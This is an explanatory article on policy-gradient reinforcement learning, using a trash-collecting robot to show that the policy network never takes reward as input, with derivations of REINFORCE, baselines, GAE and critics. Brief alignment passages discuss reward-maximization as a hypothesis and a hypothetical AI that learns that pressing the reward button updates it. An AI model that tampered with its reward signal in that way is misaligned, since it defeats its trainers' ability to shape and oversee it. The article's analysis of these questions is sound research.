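# Do policy-gradient agents ever observe their reward? What the policy network sees in REINFORCE, actor-critic methods and PPO

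## Which part of a reinforcement learning system receives the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error. The system tries actions, a number called the *reward* measures how good the results are, and actions that led to high rewards become more probable. Supervised learning, the more common kind, instead uses training examples that come with the correct answer. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's best-known textbook, define reinforcement learning in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximize the reward.

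Policy-gradient methods apply this idea directly to a neural network that chooses the actions. They include REINFORCE, the actor-critic methods and proximal policy optimization (PPO), and engineers have used them on simulated robots, video games and language models. The usual description is that an agent receives reward and learns to get more, but this doesn't specify which piece of the software receives the reward. In the standard set-ups, the network that chooses the actions does not receive it, although people who argue about whether a trained system could come to want reward often start by assuming that it does.

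### A robot, a bin and a button

For example, a small robot with a camera, wheels and a gripper might be trained to put trash in a bin. (*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, uses a similar case.) At each step, several times a second, the robot's software takes in a camera image, the *observation*, and picks one of five *actions*: drive forward, turn left, turn right, close the gripper or open it. When a piece of trash lands in the bin, a person nearby presses a button, and a training computer in the next room records a reward of 1 for that step. Every other step gets 0. Each attempt, called an *episode*, ends when the trash is in the bin or after 500 steps, and someone then carries the robot back to its starting point. The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, though many algorithms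 count later rewards for less.

The part that chooses the action is the *policy network*. An image goes in, five probabilities come out, and the robot draws one action at random according to those probabilities. Between input and output lie layers of arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, the *weights*, determine which image leads to which probabilities. One run from input to output with the weights held fixed is a *forward pass*. Writing θ for the weights, *o* for the observation and *a* for an action, the network computes

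$$\pi_\theta(a \mid o),$$

the probability of action *a* given observation *o*.

Suppose that early in training the network gives "close the gripper" a probability of 0.10 when a crumpled can lies between the jaws. In one episode the robot happens to draw that action, blunders its way to the bin and drops the can in. The person presses the button. Nothing inside the robot changes at that moment. The training computer, though, has kept a log of every step: the observation, the action, the reward. Once it has, say, twenty episodes, the *training algorithm* goes through the log and works out a small change to the weights that makes the actions from the successful episodes more probable (REINFORCE has an exact formula for this change). That change is an *update*. Afterwards the same image of the same can might yield 0.12. If *D* is the log and *U* the update rule, then

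$$\theta_{\text{new}} = U(\theta_{\text{old}}, D).$$

The reward is an argument of *U*, since it is part of *D*. It is not an argument of π.

If we replaced every reward in the log with zero before the update, the probabilities that the network computed in those twenty episodes would stay the same, and only the next set of weights would differ. If we removed the button, the person and the training computer after training, the robot would keep picking up cans, because no forward pass needs any of them. Past rewards still matter to the robot's behavior, since they are a large part of the reason its weights are what they are. But they affect the network by changing it between forward passes, and the network never receives them as input.

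### The agent in the textbook diagram

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, "agent" and "environment". One arrow, for the action, runs from the agent to the environment, and two arrows, for the state and the reward, run back. The state is the full description of the situation, while an observation may be only a part of it. Sutton and Barto present the diagram in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where they write that "the learner and decision maker is called the agent" and that, one time step after each action, "the agent receives a numerical reward".

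Both sentences are true of the trash robot if "agent" means the policy network and the training algorithm together. The network makes the decisions, and the reward arrow leads to the training algorithm, which does the learning. A reader who takes the agent box to be the neural network alone will wrongly conclude that this robot's network receives a reward as well as a state at each step.

Apart from the diagram, Sutton and Barto's textbook supports the narrower reading. It describes states as the basis on which the agent makes its choices and rewards as the signal that defines the agent's goal. The opening chapter defines a policy as a mapping from perceived states to actions, and calls the reward signal "the primary basis for altering the policy". The reward can therefore be used to change the policy without being one of its inputs.

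Other teaching material describes the agent as observing its reward. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, from Cambridge University Press, says that the agent observes both the state and the reward at each time and must then decide what to do from its "perceptual and reward information". OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* likewise says that the agent "perceives a reward signal from the environment". The same page includes sample code for a policy network whose input layer is exactly as wide as the observation. The line that produces the actions passes in only the observation, so the network has no input for a reward. OpenAI also notes that people often say "policy" where they mean "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." This habit causes confusion, because if the agent perceives reward and the policy is the agent, then the policy perceives reward, which the sample code contradicts.

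In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, Turner recommends calling the trained network a policy rather than an agent. He argues that "agent" suggests a system with goals of its own, and he wants to find out whether training produces such a system. A reviewer of the post thought that he had a valid point but took it too far. "Agent" is certainly useful in some settings. In multi-agent training, for example, several robots may all run copies of one policy, so the two words have to mean different things. For the question of where the reward goes, though, "policy" is the safer word because it names a function with a definite list of inputs.

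### Trained by reward, or built to maximize it

The computer engineer Wei Dai noticed a second ambiguity in a comment on a post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger about experiments on inner alignment (whether a trained system's own goals match its training objective). Dai wrote that "RL agent" sometimes refers to a model that a reinforcement learning algorithm has trained, and sometimes to an agent that takes reward as an input and maximizes the amount it expects to receive. A system can be one without being the other, and he suggested calling the first an "RL-trained agent" and the second a "reward-maximizer". The reply was that "RL agent" should only ever mean an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and that the other usage seemed to assume that such training always produces something that tries to maximize its reward. Dai answered that the term originally meant an agent designed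 to solve a reinforcement learning problem, and that texts using it that way are easy to find. He seems right about that. The trash robot and Dai's main example of a reward-maximizer are both called reinforcement learning agents, though they have very little machinery in common.

That example is AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets it up as an exchange in cycles. In cycle *k* the agent outputs an action $y_k$, and the environment returns an input, or percept, $x_k$. The percept has two parts, an ordinary observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The agent's policy *p* chooses each action on the basis of the whole history of actions and percepts so far, so every past reward is among the things that it reads. For an environment *q* whose workings are fully known and a lifetime of *m* cycles, Hutter defines the best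 policy as the one with the largest total reward:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \sum_{i=1}^{m} r(x_i^{pq}).$$

Here $x_i^{pq}$ is the percept that arrives in cycle *i* when *p* and *q* interact. AIXI extends this to an unknown environment by averaging over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI exists only as a definition.

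AIXI has no weights and no separate training algorithm. It learns in the sense that its history grows longer and its expectations about the environment become more precise. The same calculation reads the rewards and picks the action, so Sutton and Barto's "learner and decision maker" is a single thing here, and the reward arrow ends at the part that chooses. The formula above makes AIXI maximize reward from the start, whatever its experience. In the trash robot, the designers aim to maximize reward and the updates push in that direction, but what the policy network has become as a result is a separate question. Turner accepts that AIXI is explicitly a reward-maximizer but doubts that this bears on real systems, because as far as he knows, no system trained by reinforcement learning turns into AIXI as it becomes more capable.

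### Models that do not "get" reward

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Sam Ringer, 2022), presented as a plainer rewriting of part of Turner's essay, says bluntly that a model is never given its reward in ordinary training. Ringer had previously believed that a model receives reward the way a dog receives a biscuit. In his corrected account, the model first takes a series of actions, which the programmers collect over many episodes. They then use a reward function to determine how good the actions in each episode were. Finally, gradient descent (a procedure that works out, for each weight, which small change improves a chosen score) alters the weights so that the good actions become more likely in the next batch of episodes and the bad ones less likely.

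He then asks the reader to pretend that the model is conscious and imagine training from its perspective. It wakes up in an environment with no memories, takes some actions, and suddenly falls unconscious. Each time it wakes up again, it has no memories and its thinking is slightly different, but it hasn't experienced what changed it. This description fits the trash robot well. Some policy networks keep a memory within an episode and could carry earlier camera images forward, but they would still have no record of a reward unless someone had fed one in. Past rewards do leave a trace in the altered weights, roughly as past meals do in a person's build.

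Ringer writes that reinforcement learning is more like asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest, until eventually there is a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. This analogy is accurate about where the reward goes but less accurate about how the change happens. Breeding selects from a population of fixed animals, much like the evolutionary methods Sutton and Barto describe, which run many unchanging policies, keep the ones that earned the most reward and vary them at random. Sutton and Barto distinguish these from methods that learn from the details of individual interactions. A policy-gradient algorithm has a single network and uses the logged steps to compute which way to push each weight.

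Ringer also draws conclusions about what goals a model can have, but a description of the training loop isn't enough to support them. The mechanical claim holds for common reinforcement learning, but not for every possible system. As a reader pointed out under the post, one could build a system in which the model receives the reward value and picks its actions accordingly.

### Four things that "observing reward" can mean

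Much of the disagreement about whether a policy observes its reward comes from people who have different relations between network and reward in mind. There are at least four:

- *Reward as input.* The number itself goes into the forward pass, so that the network computes $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, r)$.
- *Reward as update signal.* The number determines the size and direction of the change to the weights.
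- *Reward as prediction.* The network's activations (the intermediate numbers that it computes during a forward pass) carry an estimate of the reward to come.
- *Reward as known fact.* The network has learned something about how its rewards come about, for instance that there is a button and who presses it.

An agent's designer chooses whether reward is an input. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a mathematical paper on rewards that depend on things an agent cannot observe, treats perceptible rewards as a special case of imperceptible ones, because a designer can always encode the reward into the observation. Hubinger's post proposed an experiment of this sort, in which the agent's observation includes the reward from its previous step, since the reward for an action arrives only after the network has chosen it. The network can also get evidence about its reward without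 being given the number, for example if the robot's camera happens to catch the person's thumb pressing the button. Finding out whether a network observes its reward therefore involves checking what the observations show as well as whether the code has a reward input.

Every policy-gradient method uses reward to update the policy network. This is the only way that reward certainly affects the trash robot's network. "Observing" is an odd word for it, because the update happens between forward passes and changes the network that would have to do the observing.

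A network can predict reward without receiving it as input, though the two are easy to confuse. Sutton and Barto call values, which estimate how much reward will follow from a state, "predictions of rewards", and many algorithms train a separate network to produce them. A policy network could also develop similar predictions on its own. For example, an activation in the trash robot might climb as the gripper nears the bin with a can in it. Button presses have regularly followed such moments, so the activation tracks the coming reward quite well. But the activation depends only on the camera image and the weights, so if the person goes home, it still climbs as the can approaches the bin, even though no reward arrives. Such activations are hard to interpret because one that represents "reward is coming" and one that represents "the can is near the bin" rise and fall together as long as someone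 is there to press the button.

An agent can know about its reward without observing the reward value. Sutton and Barto note that an agent often knows quite a bit about how its rewards depend on its actions. They still place the computation of reward outside the agent, because the boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, "not of its knowledge". Turner imagines a version of the trash-collecting AI that has correctly worked out that pressing the button triggers an update to its own network. A small network that maps camera images to wheel movements is unlikely to have this kind of knowledge, but a language model that has read about reinforcement learning may well have it before its first reward-based update.

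## How reward changes the policy in REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the simplest of the common policy-gradient algorithms, and actor-critic methods and PPO keep its basic form. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presents it for networks whose units sample their outputs at random. The name is an acronym of the update formula, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is a learning rate, which sets the step size. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline. The characteristic eligibility of a weight is the rate at which the log probability of the sampled output changes as that weight changes. For each weight, the algorithm multiplies these three numbers and adds the product to the weight.

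In Williams's equations, the probability of each output depends only on the unit's weights and the ordinary input it receives. The reward enters only the rule for changing the weights. Some of his wording still suggests that the network receives its reward. He assumes that the reward is "broadcast to all units in the net", and he describes one unit as having no "(nonreinforcement) input", as if reward were a special kind of input. Each unit in his networks carries out its own weight changes, so the reward signal used for training does physically reach the unit.

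### Deriving the update

Let τ stand for one complete episode, with all its observations and actions, and let *R*(τ) be the total reward in it. With weights θ, the policy produces episode τ with some probability $p_\theta(\tau)$, so the expected total reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

The designer wants weights that make *J* large. The gradient $\nabla J$ is the list of derivatives of *J*, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which *J* rises fastest. The weights affect how often each episode happens but not how much a given episode is worth, so *R* is a constant in the differentiation:

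$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla p_\theta(\tau).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible episode. The trash robot can only supply samples: episodes that turn up with probability $p_\theta(\tau)$. To use them, the sum has to become an average weighted by that probability. The log-derivative identity does this. Since the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, it follows that $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and therefore

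$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of an episode is a product. Some factors belong to the environment (where the can lies, how the wheels slip) and the rest are the policy's probabilities for the actions it took. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain θ. What remains is

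$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big].$$

REINFORCE estimates this expectation from the logged episodes and moves the weights a small distance α along the estimate. For a single episode,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t).$$

The reward appears here once, as a number that multiplies a vector. The vector depends only on the observations, the actions and the weights. Williams points out that a network could keep one running total per weight during the episode, and that none of these totals depends on the eventual reward. For the trash robot, the training computer could have the whole vector ready before the can drops into the bin. The button press then determines how far the weights move along the vector, and a negative reward would reverse the direction.

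The update also contains no derivative of *R*. The algorithm doesn't need to know how the reward would have changed if the can had landed an inch to the left, so it works even when the reward comes from a person pressing a button, which can't be differentiated. The tutorial *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* makes the same point and includes an experiment in which the policy draws numbers from a bell curve initially centered at 0. A draw earns 1 if it lands within 0.5 of the number 5 and 0 otherwise. The slope of this reward is zero everywhere except at two jumps, so a method that followed the slope would make no progress. REINFORCE made slow progress for a long time while the bell curve widened, then moved the center toward 5 once draws had begun to hit the target.

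The formula multiplies the gradient at every step of a successful episode by the same total reward, even at the wrong turns. Williams found the episodic version especially slow and attributed this to spreading credit and blame uniformly over the steps. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a standard refinement that multiplies each step's gradient by only the return from that step onward, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards. This changes nothing for the trash robot, because its only reward comes at the very end.

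### A choice between left and right

The smallest possible example has two actions, left and right, and no observation at all. The policy consists of two adjustable numbers, called logits, and the *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{z_L}}{e^{z_L} + e^{z_R}}.$$

With logits (0, 0), each action has probability 0.5. The gradient of log π(left) with respect to the two logits is (1 − π(left), −π(right)), which here is (0.5, −0.5). Suppose the policy draws left, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The update adds 0.1 × 1 × (0.5, −0.5) to the logits, so they become (0.05, −0.05) and the probability of left rises from 0.500 to about 0.525. The table gives this case and four others, all starting from (0, 0).

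| Action drawn | Reward | Baseline | Change to the logits | New probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | (+0.05, −0.05) | 0.525 |
| left | 2 | 0 | (+0.10, −0.10) | 0.550 |
| left | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | 0.500 |
| right | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.500 |
| right | 0 | 1 | (+0.05, −0.05) | 0.525 |

A reward of 2 moves the logits exactly as far as a reward of 1 would with the learning rate doubled. A reward of 1 against a baseline of 1 leaves them unchanged. The top and bottom rows produce identical weights, although in one the agent chose left and received a reward of 1, and in the other it chose right and received 0 against a baseline of 1. Someone who inspected the logits afterwards could not tell which had happened, or that any reward had been involved.

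### Subtracting a baseline

The baseline in the third row removes the update for that draw, but it doesn't alter the average update. Suppose that left always earns a reward of 1 and right always earns 0. The policy changes only when it draws left if there is no baseline, and only when it draws right if the baseline is 1. It draws each action half the time, so the average change is (0.025, −0.025) in both cases.

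This holds for any baseline *b* that does not depend on the action. The baseline's contribution to the expected gradient, for a given observation *o*, is −*b* times

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid o) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid o) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The first step uses the log-derivative identity again, and the last uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Williams proves it the same way. The baseline may depend on the observation or on rewards from earlier episodes, since *b* is still the same for every action in the sum. If *b* depended on the action, it could not be factored out of the sum and the proof would fail. For example, if the algorithm subtracted each action's average reward from the rewards for that action, the updates would average to zero and the policy would never learn which action was better.

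A baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose that left gives a reward of 11 and right gives 10, with the probabilities still equal. Without a baseline, the gradient for the left logit is +5.5 when the policy draws left and −5.0 when it draws right. The average, +0.25, is correct, but each sample is roughly twenty times that size, and about half have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5, both draws give +0.25, which removes the noise.

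Williams explains that if the rewards are always positive and there is no baseline, whichever action the policy draws becomes more probable, and a simple unit performs a kind of biased random walk that can end at the worse action. Any baseline between the two rewards removes this problem. The baseline that minimizes noise differs somewhat from the average reward. If left has a probability of 0.9 in the example above, the average reward is 10.9, but a baseline of 10.1 eliminates the noise. Williams notes that this baseline is harder to estimate, and that Dayan found only a slight gain from using it in simulations.

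The bell-curve tutorial tested a running average of past rewards as the baseline, on a version of its task with random noise in the reward. The policy settled near the target with the baseline, and training was highly unstable without it. Actor-critic methods instead train a second network to supply the baseline. Neither baseline changes what the policy receives during a forward pass, because the subtraction happens in the training algorithm.

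### Two reward functions, one set of weights

A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a reward to every possible event, including those that never happen. One reward function for the trash robot gives a step a reward of 1 if a piece of trash lands in the bin, and another gives it 1 if the button is pressed, no matter who or what presses it. In training, the person presses the button exactly when trash lands in the bin. Suppose also that the robot never bumps into the button.

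If two training runs, one under each rule, have the same starting weights, random draws and room conditions, their first batches of episodes are identical. Both rules assign these episodes the same rewards, so the two logs match. Because the new weights are a function of the old weights and the log, $\theta_{\text{new}} = U(\theta_{\text{old}}, D)$, they match as well. The same holds for every later batch, and the two robots finish training with identical weights.

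A third rule could give a reward of 1,000 for driving down the stairs, and the weights would again come out the same as long as no episode reached the stairs. They would also be the same whether the 1 in the log came from a person, a sensor in the bin or a text file. The update uses the reward values from the visited episodes, but not the function that produced them or any record of where they came from.

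Both robots will also behave the same way in situations that did not come up in training, because they are the same network. That behavior may be quite systematic. But if one of the robots later comes across an unguarded button, the reward that the second rule would have given for pressing it will have had no influence on what the robot does.

This argument is about actual runs. The expected reward *J* includes every episode with a nonzero probability, and softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. The two rules therefore define different functions *J* with different gradients whenever the robot has any chance of reaching the button. With other random draws, the robot might hit the button on the third day, and the logs and weights under the two rules would differ from that batch on.

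Williams also distinguishes REINFORCE from "model-based" algorithms, by which he means algorithms that learn an explicit model of how reward depends on the network's input and output, and use it to adjust the weights. A simpler, local version only tracks the average reward for each action. Williams writes that REINFORCE "fails to be model-based even in this local sense".

### The objection that the algorithm still climbs expected reward

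The derivation began with *J*, the expected reward. Williams proves that the average REINFORCE update never points in a direction that decreases expected reward, and that it is proportional to the gradient when all weights share one learning rate. The procedure therefore optimizes reward, so it may seem like a quibble to deny that the agent does.

Turner accepts the mathematics but thinks it describes the update. The training algorithm estimates $\nabla J$, while the policy network computes π, which contains neither *J* nor *R*. He therefore describes reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* as something that makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. For example, the two-action policy's logits might be (4, −4) after many updates, which gives left a probability of about 0.9997. The policy now earns nearly the maximum reward, but it consists of two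 numbers, and neither is an estimate of reward or a plan to get any. A large network could contain such estimates or plans. The derivation doesn't imply that it will or rule it out, and whether selection for reward tends to produce them is a separate question.

A review of Turner's essay makes a similar distinction. It says he refutes people who think reward is by definition a trained agent's target, but that there may be good arguments for taking reward-maximization seriously as a hypothesis.

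Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he withdrew this claim as not true in general. The gradient raises the probability of the logged action through whichever weights affect it most. If the trash robot closed its gripper after sampling an action that the policy had given a probability of 0.10, most of the network's computation favored other actions, and an update that makes closing the gripper more probable need not strengthen that computation.

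The objection is stronger for algorithms that theorems guarantee will reach the best possible policy with enough training, since that policy would act like a reward-maximizer whatever it contained. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes values back from each state to its neighbors. A huge reward in a remote state eventually affects the choices everywhere else. If people learned this way, he writes, the reward from drugs on the other side of the world would force them to travel there. He thinks the conditions of these theorems fail for real agents, which cannot safely try every action. REINFORCE has a weaker guarantee even in theory. Williams says it need not reach even a local maximum (a point that no small change improves), though one might expect it to. Even with two actions, a simple version of the algorithm always has some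 chance of settling permanently on the worse one.

### Whether the update in practice is a gradient at all

Most implementations also depart from the derivation. They use a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward *k* steps in the future counts only $\gamma^k$ times its value. Let $G_t$ be the discounted return from step *t*. The gradient of the expected discounted return from the start of the episode is

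$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big].$$

With γ = 0.99, the outer factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks the contribution of step 300 to about 5% of its size. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, and found that all eight omit this factor. Only one of the eight accompanying papers acknowledged the omission, and two made false claims about which gradient their algorithms follow. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) also notes that researchers have often mistaken the formula without $\gamma^t$ for the gradient of the discounted objective.

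Nota and Thomas use an example with two states to prove that the shortened formula is not, in general, the gradient of any objective. In state 1, one action leads to state 2 and the other ends the episode, and neither earns a reward. In state 2, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. Each state has its own weight, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the better actions. The expected return is $p_1 p_2$ without discounting and $\gamma p_1 p_2$ with it. The first component of the shortened update is the derivative of the discounted return, and the second is the derivative of the undiscounted return. With γ = 0.9 and both probabilities at 0.5, the components are 0.1125 and 0.125, whereas either true gradient would have two equal components.

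If the two components here were the gradient of a smooth function, differentiating the first component by the second weight would give the same result as differentiating the second component by the first weight. Whenever γ is below 1, the two results differ at every point, so no function has these components as its gradient. If they were the slopes of a landscape, a walker could return to the starting point at a different height, which is impossible.

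In the two-state example this does no harm, because both components always push toward the better actions. The result is much worse in a second example from Nota and Thomas. A single weight governs the choice in every state, and γ is 0, so the algorithm credits each action only with its immediate reward. In the first state, action A earns 1 and action B loses 1. In the next, A loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while B earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. The correct discounted gradient counts only the first state and favors A. The shortened update counts both states equally, and it favors B because the immediate difference in the second state is twice as large. The policy drifts toward always choosing B, which gives the lowest possible return with or without discounting.

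Setting γ to 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say similar cases exist at 0.99 or higher if episodes are long enough. They also say that methods without the outer factor remain effective in practice, and that the reason is an open question. So the objection that these algorithms climb expected reward is exactly right for REINFORCE as derived, but only loosely right for many of the algorithms based on it. Both the objection and this result concern the update, not what the policy network computes.

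The proof doesn't apply without discounting, or to one-step episodes, where there is no later step to discount. PPO's objective for a fixed batch of logged data does have a gradient, too. Training a language model on questions with right or wrong answers can be treated as a one-step problem, with the whole answer as a single action. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives what several algorithms maximize in this setting. Plain REINFORCE maximizes the probability *t* of a correct answer, averaged over the questions. GRPO, which rescales each reward by comparison with other answers to the same question, maximizes something close to the average of $\arcsin(\sqrt{t})$. That curve is steep near 0 and 1, so a small gain on a question that the model gets right 1% of the time counts about five times as much as the same gain at 50%. The grader gives the same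 rewards of 0 or 1 under both algorithms, and the objectives differ only because the training code turns those rewards into different multipliers.

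## How a critic turns rewards into advantages

REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for each action by a return, so a good turn early in an episode gets no credit if the trash robot drops the can much later. Actor-critic methods reduce this problem by pairing the policy network, called the *actor*, with a second network, the *critic*, which learns to predict returns. The training algorithm compares what happened after each action with the critic's predictions and uses the difference as the multiplier.

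### A network that predicts the return

The *value function* of a policy gives the average discounted return from a given situation onward, if that policy keeps choosing the actions:

$$V^{\pi}(o) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, o_t = o\Big].$$

Textbooks usually define it for the full state. If it is defined for an observation instead, the average also runs over the parts of the state that the observation leaves out. A related function, $Q^\pi(o, a)$, gives the average return if the policy first takes action *a* and then continues as usual. The *advantage* of an action is the difference $A^\pi(o,a) = Q^\pi(o,a) - V^\pi(o)$. For the trash robot without discounting, $V^\pi$ is the probability that the can ends up in the bin. If that probability is 0.5 on average and 0.6 after a left turn, the left turn has an advantage of 0.1.

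*TPPO* (2026) derives the same interpretation for language models trained on answers graded right or wrong. The critic estimates the probability that continuations from the policy that produced the current batch will succeed, so the correct estimate changes as the policy does.

Nobody knows $V^\pi$ exactly, so the critic $V_\phi$, with weights φ, has to learn it from the log. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe the simplest method, which is to choose φ to make

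$$\sum_n \big(V_\phi(o_n) - G_n\big)^2$$

small, where $G_n$ is the discounted return that followed observation $o_n$. In their simulated-robot experiments, the critic had the same layers as the policy network but only one output number.

The critic's only input is the observation. The reward appears in the target $G_n$, from which the critic's prediction is subtracted. Once training has fixed φ, the critic can make predictions without rewards.

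### Temporal-difference errors and GAE

One step after an action, the training algorithm has the actual reward for that step and can run the critic on the next observation. The *temporal-difference error* (TD error) combines them:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(o_{t+1}) - V_\phi(o_t).$$

If the critic matched the true value function of the full state, the average of $\delta_t$ over everything that might happen next would be exactly the advantage. Since the critic is only approximate, $\delta_t$ includes its mistakes. The algorithm can rely on the critic less by using actual rewards for longer. Adding the next error gives

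$$\delta_t + \gamma \delta_{t+1} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 V_\phi(o_{t+2}) - V_\phi(o_t),$$

because the prediction for the step in between cancels. Continuing to the end of the episode leaves the actual return minus $V_\phi(o_t)$, which involves much less of the critic but a lot more noise.

*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed, takes an average over all of these lengths. The weight on each extra step shrinks by a factor λ between 0 and 1, and the average simplifies to

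$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Setting λ to 0 leaves only the TD error. Setting it to 1 gives $G_t - V_\phi(o_t)$, which is REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline. The critic can then be badly wrong without biasing the average update, because its prediction for $o_t$ doesn't depend on the action. For any smaller λ, the formula also includes the critic's prediction for $o_{t+1}$, which does depend on the action because the action helped to produce that observation. The critic's errors can then bias the average update by making some actions look better or worse than they are.

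GAE introduces this bias but reduces noise. Schulman and colleagues got their best results on a simulated two-legged walker with λ between 0.96 and 0.99. They found that λ = 0 caused too much bias and poor performance. On a task where the robot had to stand up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 worked about equally well.

### The last three steps before the bin

Suppose that the trash robot, with the can in its gripper, turns left, drives forward and opens the gripper. The can lands in the bin. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the critic's values for the three observations are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. There is no discounting, and the value after the episode ends is 0. The TD errors are

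$$\delta_1 = 0 + 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1, \quad \delta_2 = 0 + 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2, \quad \delta_3 = 1 + 0 - 0.8 = 0.2.$$

The advantages are easiest to calculate from last to first. With λ = 0.95, the third is 0.2, the second is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.39, and the first is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.39 ≈ 0.47.

| Action | Reward | Critic's value | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
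| turn left | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| drive forward | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| open gripper | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

With λ = 0, the left turn's advantage of 0.1 comes entirely from the critic's predictions, because the turn's own reward was 0 and the button press two steps later isn't part of the calculation. If the can had bounced off the rim instead, the last reward would have been 0 and the last TD error −0.8, but the left turn's advantage would still have been 0.1, so the update would have made the turn more probable even though the episode failed. With λ = 0.95, the turn's advantage would have been about −0.43.

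A three-step episode understates how much the critic matters at ordinary settings. Without discounting, a reward that arrives $l$ steps after an action has weight $\lambda^l$ in that action's advantage. For $\lambda = 0.95$ and a delay of 100 steps, this weight is about 0.6%. An early action in a long episode therefore gets almost all its credit from changes in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen steps.

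The critic learned those predictions from earlier button presses. It will also learn from this episode, in which all three observations have a target of 1, but Schulman and colleagues update the policy first. If the critic learned first and fitted the new data perfectly, it would output 1 for all three observations. The TD errors would then all be 0, and the policy wouldn't change, even though the robot had just earned a reward.

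### One number per action, only during the update

In REINFORCE with a simple baseline, the multiplier is calculated directly from logged rewards, but with a critic and λ below 1, it depends partly on a learned prediction of reward. An action can become more probable because it led to an observation to which the critic assigns a high value, even if no reward followed. The actor's update has the same form as in REINFORCE, with the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ in place of the return. The advantage is one number per logged action, and the algorithm treats it as a constant. If the actor and critic share no layers, the critic's computations don't enter the actor's forward pass, so deleting the critic after training would not change the robot's behavior.

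The two trash robots with different reward rules but identical logs would still end up identical if their critics started out the same, because the critics would learn from the same log. A critic therefore doesn't give training access to rewards that never occurred.

In the comments under *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a reader objected that Ringer had described only the simplest algorithms, and that many popular methods add a learned value function that may "see" the rewards directly. Ringer replied that this changes nothing for the policy network, which still takes in the environment and chooses actions, and that the advantages matter only afterwards, when the programmers work out how good those actions were. The reader then explained that they had meant the value function, which is trained directly on rewards, and not the policy.

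An ordinary critic, like the actor, has no reward input, so even the critic "sees" the reward only in a loose sense. The logged reward is read by the code that computes returns and TD errors, which is not part of a neural network.

### How well critics predict

If the critic's predictions are poor, the number that scales the actor's update may have little to do with the reward the action leads to. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested critics' predictions in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, using simulated robots trained with PPO and TRPO, an earlier algorithm that PPO simplifies. They trained each critic to match its own previous prediction plus the GAE advantage. On a two-legged walking task, the critics matched these targets closely, even on data they had not trained on, but their predictions of the actual returns were off by about 50%. A critic can fit its targets well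 and still predict the returns poorly because the targets include the previous critic's predictions.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much the critics reduced noise in the gradient by estimating it repeatedly from fresh data and checking how well the estimates agreed. The critics improved agreement only a little over no baseline, while a much more accurate value function, fitted to five million steps, improved it far more. Yet agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with a critic. The critics evidently helped a lot despite being wrong by half, and Ilyas and colleagues left open whether they did something besides reducing noise.

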